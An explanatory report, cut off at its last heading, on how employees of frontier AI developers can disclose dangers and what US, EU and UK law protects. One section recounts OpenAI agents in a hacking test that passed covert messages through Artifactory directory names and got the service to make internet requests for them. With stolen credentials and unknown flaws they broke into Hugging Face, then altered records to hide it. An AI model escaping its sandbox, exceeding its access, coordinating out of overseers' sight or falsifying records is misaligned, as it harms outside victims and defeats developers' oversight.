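# Employee disclosure, press exposure and public pressure on AI developers

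## Why would anyone go outside the company and the regulator?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main Western examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI). People who work for these companies sometimes learn of a danger or broken promise that nobody outside knows about. They can tell a manager, the board or a government agency. They can also tell a journalist or the public, and outsiders can then use the information to press the company to change. Public pressure here means attempts by people without formal authority over a company to change its conduct by harming its interests or offering it benefits.

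Going to the press or the public usually carries more risk for the employee than reporting internally, and it can do harm if the information is sensitive. People do it anyway, mostly because outsiders see little of what happens in these companies and because the official routes can fail.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can test an AI model once a company has released it. Before that, almost everything happens on the company's own computers. Unwanted behaviour can appear during training, months before release, and some models are never released. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run versions internally that are more capable than the public ones, sometimes with fewer safeguards. If so, the gap between what staff know and what governments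 know will grow.

Companies decide how much the public learns about their test results and spending. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during one sample week in July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Outsiders cannot check that figure or find out the share in other weeks. Incidents can stay hidden too. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June.

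California's governor asked a group of academics to study the problem before the state legislated. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and testing before release. They named whistleblower protection as a key way to reduce it, because staff can reveal what developers do not publish.

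### The Hugging Face incident

The event that brought this to wide public attention began as an internal test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used the ExploitGym benchmark, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands on a computer) must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access. The only opening it gave them was Artifactory, an internal service from which they could install software packages.

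Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory's directory names, and they got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for them. On 10 July an agent found and shared 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July agents exploited two previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A day later they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters.

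OpenAI learned that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and said it could not tell which model was behind it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. One of them was a research prototype that the company had never planned to release.

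One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training. Another came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know the board existed.

For weeks, outsiders thought one or two agents were involved. OpenAI then let in three researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack itself. OpenAI's own report, published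 the same day, gave no number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The terms of that investigation affect how far to trust it. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that every important redaction was marked. They also admit that METR relies on good relations with the companies, and that while drafting they kept in mind that a report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They stand by their findings, and nothing in the published record contradicts the numbers. But the best outside evidence on the incident exists because OpenAI permitted it. As Platformer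 pointed out, the company had no duty to publish this much detail.

Other developers checked their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had also broken out of an isolated test environment, and Google and Meta later reported cases. According to the Hindustan Times, Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months. METR had already documented dozens across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

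The public was paying attention by then. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 US adults that closed on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused, because the three-point rise is within sampling error and the heads of the largest developers were themselves calling for a slowdown by September.

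The victim spoke first in this case, and there was no whistleblower. If the agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems but harmed nobody outside the company, only its staff could have told the public.

### Whistleblowing, leaking, dissent and campaigning

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the company's safety oversight groups about the firings, which they feared would discourage colleagues from speaking freely about safety. They also posted the letter online, which made it a public disclosure as well, meaning the release of inside information to the press or the public. OpenAI disputes their account, saying publicly that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information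 and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Scripps News reported.

A leak is an unauthorised, usually anonymous release of confidential information, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing. In late September 2026 Reuters described the contents of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing was still confidential, which suggests somebody with access had passed it on. It contained striking warnings about AI but no evidence of misconduct.

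Public dissent is criticism that a current or former insider makes under their own name, and it need not involve any secret. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that same month and wrote on the social network X that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Such statements carry weight because of who is speaking and what they have presumably seen.

Campaigners were never insiders. A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Campaigners rely heavily on the other three groups for their facts.

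A single act can fall under more than one of these headings, as the OpenAI letter did. The distinctions still matter because legal protection depends largely on what a person reveals and to whom.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. It distinguishes exit, which means leaving, from voice, which means complaining in the hope of changing things. For example, a dissatisfied customer can switch brands or write to the manufacturer. Exit is simple, but management may never learn why the person left. Voice gives management more information but puts a greater burden on the person who speaks.

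Hirschman was most interested in how exit and voice interact. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its sharpest critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough for voice to work.

Employees of AI companies have tried most combinations of exit and voice. Coxon used both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of keeping AI systems acting as their makers intend), stayed in the job and said publicly that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing humanity within a decade. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, had worked there on what happens when models hack through the infrastructure around them. After the break-in, Herbert-Voss told a reporter for KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's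 AI Law* that the difficulty of defending against this was one reason for leaving to start a security company. A resignation on its own gives the public very little information. It also has a drawback that Hirschman's customers did not face, because a researcher who leaves can no longer see the internal models, and in such a fast-moving field their knowledge soon goes out of date.

### The usual order, and how reports stall

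An employee with a concern normally starts with a manager, who knows the work and may be able to fix the problem the same day. The next step is a senior executive, a confidential hotline, or the board. OpenAI, for instance, has a Safety and Security Committee that oversaw its review of the July incident. The third step is an outside authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general, and the last is the press and the public.

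That order makes sense because each step puts the information before more people who know less about the details, and the employee has less control over what they do with it. Some information is also dangerous in itself. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which other companies use too. An employee who published those flaws before the vendor had repaired them would have made them available to criminal hackers.

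The case for going further begins when a report has gone to the proper place and the danger has not been reduced as a result. Sometimes nobody replies, or the warning never reaches anyone who understands it. Something close to this happened with the late-May observations at OpenAI, where some staff had seen the behaviour but the people who later had to make decisions had not heard of it.

A regulator may receive a report but lack the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that information could remain with a state agency that has limited authority, and note that some state laws restrict what an agency can share about a company's internal use of its models. The federal government, which would have to deal with a national security threat, might then never learn of it.

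Or the company may have broken no law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act that requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Under their shared definition, three of the four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. They think the exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI was not testing for an escape, but they doubt that the incident meets the catastrophic-risk condition. They wrote in July, before anyone outside knew that the agents had tried to hide their actions by altering the records of them. That evidence strengthens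 the case for deception but does not resolve the doubt about catastrophic risk.

A conflict of interest can stall a report even when no one acts in bad faith. The fired OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to groups within the company whose decision they were contesting. Outside checkers can have a milder conflict, as METR's footnote about its relations with the companies shows. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, has complained that the companies are drawing up their own auditing standards instead of asking the centre for more oversight.

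Finally, a report can meet the legal deadline and still arrive too late for anyone outside to help. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so OpenAI could have waited until 4 August if the law had applied. The agents had taken about two days to get from their first Hugging Face credentials to administrator-level access.

### Who owns the main developers

Ownership affects how much outsiders can learn by right, because a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish information that a private one can keep to itself. In December 2026 the main developers stand as follows:

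- OpenAI is private. It filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026, and its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027, according to the Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 in an interview that Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported.
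- Anthropic is listed. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, though its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains.
- xAI is part of a listed group. SpaceX owns it, and SpaceX went public in June 2026 (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the date).
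- Google DeepMind is part of a listed group, Alphabet.
- Meta is listed, and develops its AI models in-house.

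## Which routes can an employee take, and what does the law protect?

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it, for example by dismissing, demoting or threatening to sue the employee. Most private-sector workers in the United States have little such protection by default. Their employment is usually "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. Federal whistleblower statutes cover particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food and workplace safety, and none is about AI.

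State law fills part of the gap. Courts in many states let employees sue over a dismissal that violates clear public policy, but according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, employees can rarely predict whether a court would side with them. So two people who reveal the same fact can have very different legal protection, depending on whom they told and where they work.

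### California's two statutes

Many people who build frontier models work in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The employee need not be right, but must have had reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. The section does not cover contractors, although AI companies use many of them to test models.

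Ordinary whistleblower law also does not cover dangers that break no law, and many of the dangers from AI break none. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter of June 2024 in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

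California's legislature responded with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, gives special rights to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge, control or respond to the risk of a critical safety incident. Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can count as a critical safety incident, so a court could decide that all information-security staff qualify. A court could also limit the term to a few members of the safety team.

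A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

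LawAI's main objection is that hardly anyone can calculate this in advance. This part of the law doesn't protect an employee who expects 49 deaths, or one who fears a huge cyberattack directed by a human. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a serious danger to a single person.

The employee may report to the state attorney general, to a "federal authority", to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, campaigners or private evaluators. It also does not include the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, though any employee can report a breach of the law to that office under section 1102.5.

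That older section may turn out to be the more useful of the two, because SB 53 created new violations that employees can report under it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, to publish a safety framework setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer must also comply with that framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. A company that skips a test its framework promises is therefore breaking state law, and any employee, covered or not, can report it. Showing that a promised test never took place is much easier than showing that a model could kill more than 50 people.

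Developers above the $500 million threshold must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, but not with any officer or director accused in a report. LawAI points out that the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test than good faith. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify employees who report anonymously.

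If a dispute reaches court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the employee's lawsuit is a far greater risk to a company of this size.

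This burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections played no part and that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's clause on catastrophic danger would probably not have helped her, because it does not cover harm to children from a consumer product, so she would have needed to point to a breach of some law.

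There is no public record yet of how often anyone uses these rights. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

### The hotline and the board

A hotline report goes to the company's own staff, usually in its compliance or legal department, who can interview people, collect documents and alert whoever has the power to stop a release. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) commits to acknowledging a report of misconduct within two business days and, in normal circumstances, giving an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. A researcher who thinks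 the company is taking a bad risk may therefore learn only that the right executives have decided to take it.

The law protects an internal report if it concerns a breach of the law or, for covered employees, a catastrophic danger. A disagreement about an ordinary risk is protected only by the company's promise. Such promises usually create no enforceable rights, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. The assessment also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Employees who report internally can therefore still face retaliation, but the figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than other routes, since most people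 with a concern probably tell their employer first.

A board can order an inquiry into the chief executive or stop a launch, which a hotline investigator cannot do. Reporting directly to a director should be protected under California law, since a director has authority over the employee, but reaching one can be hard. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether a concern goes up to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI found nothing in the policy that lets an employee who disagrees with the outcome go to the committee directly.

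### Officials, legislators and outside evaluators

The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks SB 53, but this route is weak if the developer has broken no law. LawAI notes that in that case the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, the Office of Emergency Services cannot clearly compel a company to change anything, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public will not normally see it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

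The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of lawful dangers, so an employee reporting one has good reason to leave out the technical detail or get legal advice first.

A member of Congress can question a company publicly, and a congressional committee can hold hearings and demand documents. But SB 53 does not define "federal authority", so a member may or may not count as one. Both LawAI and Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* raise this problem. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give evidence to a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing, so formal testimony is probably safer than a private call to a senator's aide. OpenAI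 goes further than the statute and promises not to retaliate for good-faith reports to Congress.

An outside evaluator such as METR can judge whether a technical worry is serious, which few officials or reporters can do. But it can usually examine only what the company lets it see, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, and it can't make the company act. Neither California statute protects an employee who takes confidential information to a private evaluator. They may protect one who takes it to the US government's own centre for testing AI models, which is part of the Department of Commerce and so presumably a federal authority. SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluators if a developer retaliates against them for reporting what they found.

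### Why going to the press is mostly unprotected

A journalist can check a claim, find other sources and publish the result to millions of people, but cannot order a company to do anything. Whistleblowers usually contact the media only after raising concerns informally, often more than once, and then trying an official channel, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a reporter who has worked with many of them.

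Neither California statute protects disclosures to the press, so a company can fire an employee who talks to a reporter and sue them for breach of confidence or for revealing trade secrets. LawAI notes that this is true even when the danger may be imminent. OpenAI's policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. In a summary published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by saying that its technology is important to US national security.

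There are serious reasons to restrict which technical details an employee may give the press. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's researcher and obtain the rival's methods under cover of whistleblowing. A published account of a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. But these reasons do not really explain why the law should let a company dismiss an employee for telling a reporter that a safety test never happened, since that reveals nothing a competitor could use.

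A signed public statement is safer if it relies only on public facts, because it then breaks no duty of confidence. But an at-will employer can usually still dismiss the signatory, and some employees have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activity, so someone there who publicly supports an AI bill is better protected than someone who publicly attacks their employer's latest model.

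Labour law provides a partial exception. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union, and this can include talking to the press. It does not cover supervisors or contractors. Employees lose the protection if they give away trade secrets, or if they disparage the company's products without connecting the criticism to a dispute about their work. The Act does not normally protect employees who act only out of concern for the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nurses in New York State who had called a government hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they had called on the residents' behalf, not their own.

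An AI researcher who tells a newspaper that a model endangers the public is in much the same position as the nurses. A group of researchers who say their company punishes staff for raising safety problems has a better case, because they are talking about their own working conditions. Colleagues who protested together about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 could make that argument.

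### New York, Illinois and the bill in Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not appear to contain a whistleblower section like California's. New York may have less need for one because its general law already covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois has a similar general rule, independent of its own frontier AI law, SB 315. It covers anyone employed in the state who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses such a danger. Neither state sets anything like California's threshold of 50 casualties. Most of the people concerned are unlikely to benefit from these rules, however, because the main developers have their headquarters in California.

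A federal law would remove these differences. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties on 15 May 2025, would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let a foreign state steal a model, as well as any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that their company had failed to deal with, whether or not it was illegal. No contract could waive these rights. However, the bill protects only reports to officials or within the company. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) conclude that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

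The bill has not passed. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. The bill does have support, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in its favour, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

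Congress could also weaken California's protections. A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive. If the bill removed SB 53's transparency rules, employees would also lose most of the new grounds for a report under section 1102.5.

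### Europe protects some public disclosure

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects an employee who goes public in two situations. The first is when they have reported to a public authority, either directly or after an internal report, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

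The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, not dangers in general. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, write in any official EU language and receive replies through a secure inbox. A report through the tool counts as a report to an authority, so it can start the waiting period for a later public disclosure.

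Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has its own, older rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a breach of a legal obligation (including one under another country's law) or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The strictest conditions apply to "wider disclosure", such as talking to a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. They must also have already raised the matter with the employer or an official regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, in some cases, the destruction of evidence. Their choice of recipient must also be reasonable in the circumstances. If the failure is exceptionally serious, the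 worker can go straight to the press if that is reasonable.

### One skipped test under three laws

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to testing whether a new model can help people make biological weapons, then releases the model without doing the test. A safety researcher reports this through the company's anonymous channel, hears nothing for five months, and then tells a reporter.

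If she works in San Francisco, both California statutes cover her internal report, since the skipped test breaches SB 53. The company's five months of silence are a further breach, because it owed her monthly updates. She could report both breaches to the attorney general with full protection. But neither statute covers what she tells the reporter, and the company could dismiss her for it. She might argue that the company was really punishing her for the internal report. It would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the leak alone, which would not be very difficult if she admitted to the leak.

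In Paris, five months of silence from the company would not on its own protect her for going to the press. The Directive also requires a report to an authority, so she should have used the AI Office's tool and waited for an answer before talking to the reporter. OpenAI's summary of the law for its European staff is unclear on this point, because it describes public disclosure as potentially protected after a report "internally and/or to a competent authority". An employee who relied on that wording could go to the press too early. The Paris employee might still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to think that the released model was an imminent danger, or if French law gives more protection than the Directive, as it may.

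In London she would probably be protected. The breach of California law counts, and so does the danger to health, with no minimum number of victims. Her unanswered report to her employer meets the requirement to raise the matter there first. A tribunal would still ask whether it was reasonable to go to a reporter, considering how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing, what the company had done about it and whether she had followed its procedures. She would lose the protection if she sold the story, and she would weaken her case if she handed over files the reporter did not need.

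### Company policies and the campaign to publish them

A published whistleblowing policy lets employees see in advance how the company says it will treat them, and lets outsiders compare that with the law. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its exit contracts. As of July 2025, no other frontier AI developer had. On 30 July, AIWI launched a campaign backed by more than 30 organisations and experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) asked the companies first to publish their policies and then to show how well they worked.

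One of the companies sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, confirmed this to Transformer but did not name the company. The Information has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly support SB 53.

By January 2026 the campaign had partly succeeded. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it covers only those breaches. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its 3-page policy with a 13-page one. In AIWI's judgment, the new text at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. At that point xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published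 no policy, and no company had released figures on how many reports it received or their outcomes. Anthropic posted a revised version of its policy in March 2026, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

It is hard to know how much credit the campaign deserves. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI's criticisms arrived. Both companies also acted within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, and that law required them to have an anonymous channel and tell staff about their rights. The campaign may have influenced the decision to publish, which the law did not require.

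OpenAI's policy is the more detailed one, and in some ways it is more generous than California law. It covers contractors and agents as well as employees. It applies to safety concerns far short of a catastrophe, such as misleading outputs or gaps in testing, and lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first. However, AIWI found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, and has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees could not tell from the policy.

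When a company keeps its whistleblowing policy private, outsiders have to rely on the company's own description of it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that, in a survey for the institute's AI Safety Index, xAI said it had a non-public policy and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

### Lawyers and support organisations

An employee can talk to a lawyer before deciding anything. Doing this first matters because legal protection can depend on whom the employee tells, and one conversation with the wrong person can forfeit it. The lawyer should be the employee's own. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and need not pass it on to the government. An independent lawyer can check the employee's contract and share agreements,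 work out which statutes apply, and advise on which documents the employee may lawfully keep.

AIWI puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and with other non-profits that support whistleblowers. It also offers guidance on communicating securely and grants towards the cost of a legal defence. Insiders who are not sure that their worry is justified can use its Third Opinion service to put a question anonymously to independent experts, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. This may be the best first step for a researcher who has noticed something odd in a model's behaviour, since asking does no harm if there turns out to be an innocent explanation.

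## How do companies deter disclosure, and what has limited them?

AI developers generally have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything worth disclosing, and the agreement still binds them after they leave. Companies seldom need to enforce it in court, because someone with a worrying document usually can't predict whether a judge would excuse them for sharing it, and the company can afford a much longer lawsuit.

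### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement covers what an employee learns at work. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. Companies usually ask departing employees to sign one, often in exchange for severance pay.

Equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value, also gives a company leverage over its staff. It often makes up most of a tech employee's pay, as Business Insider noted in its coverage of OpenAI. It "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Shares in a private company can't be sold on an exchange, so employees normally wait for the company to organise a sale to investors, called a tender offer. A company can threaten to cancel a former employee's equity, or exclude them from tender offers so that they keep equity they can't turn into cash.

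Even without a contract, trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a model's design, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can ask a court for damages and an order against further disclosure, and deliberate theft can be a crime. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files before starting a job at OpenAI. That case involved a rival, and no frontier AI developer appears to have brought such a suit against an employee for revealing a safety problem, but a cautious employee will still worry about being the first to be sued.

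### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned because he no longer trusted the company to handle human-level AI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement and he refused. The New York Times later reported that he expected refusing to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

OpenAI's joining papers required employees to sign a "general release" on leaving or lose their vested equity. Such a release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes. OpenAI's version, which staff saw only when they left, also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and signatories could not reveal that this promise existed. Piper (2024) published the terms in the online magazine Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*.

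Altman apologised on X the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published leaked documents that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to cancel former employees' equity or to stop them selling it. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on documents dated 10 April 2023, though a signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Most departing employees had signed the agreement. In one leaked email, an OpenAI representative told an employee who wanted two more weeks to review it that not signing "could impact your equity".

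Within a week of the first story, OpenAI apologised again, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's statement. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so even he was not completely free to speak.

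If OpenAI's account is right, nobody ever lost vested equity. The threat still kept people quiet for about five years. OpenAI probably retreated quickly in part because the clause affected the savings of all current employees, who would each leave one day. Few safety disclosures give colleagues such a personal reason to be angry. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies dread their staff concluding that they work for "the bad guys", because it makes recruiting and keeping talent harder.

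No court ever ruled on the agreement. A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the agreement was unenforceable because staff could not have known what they would have to sign and got nothing new in return. Its author had not seen the contracts or checked California law. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them.

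### The "Right to Warn" letter

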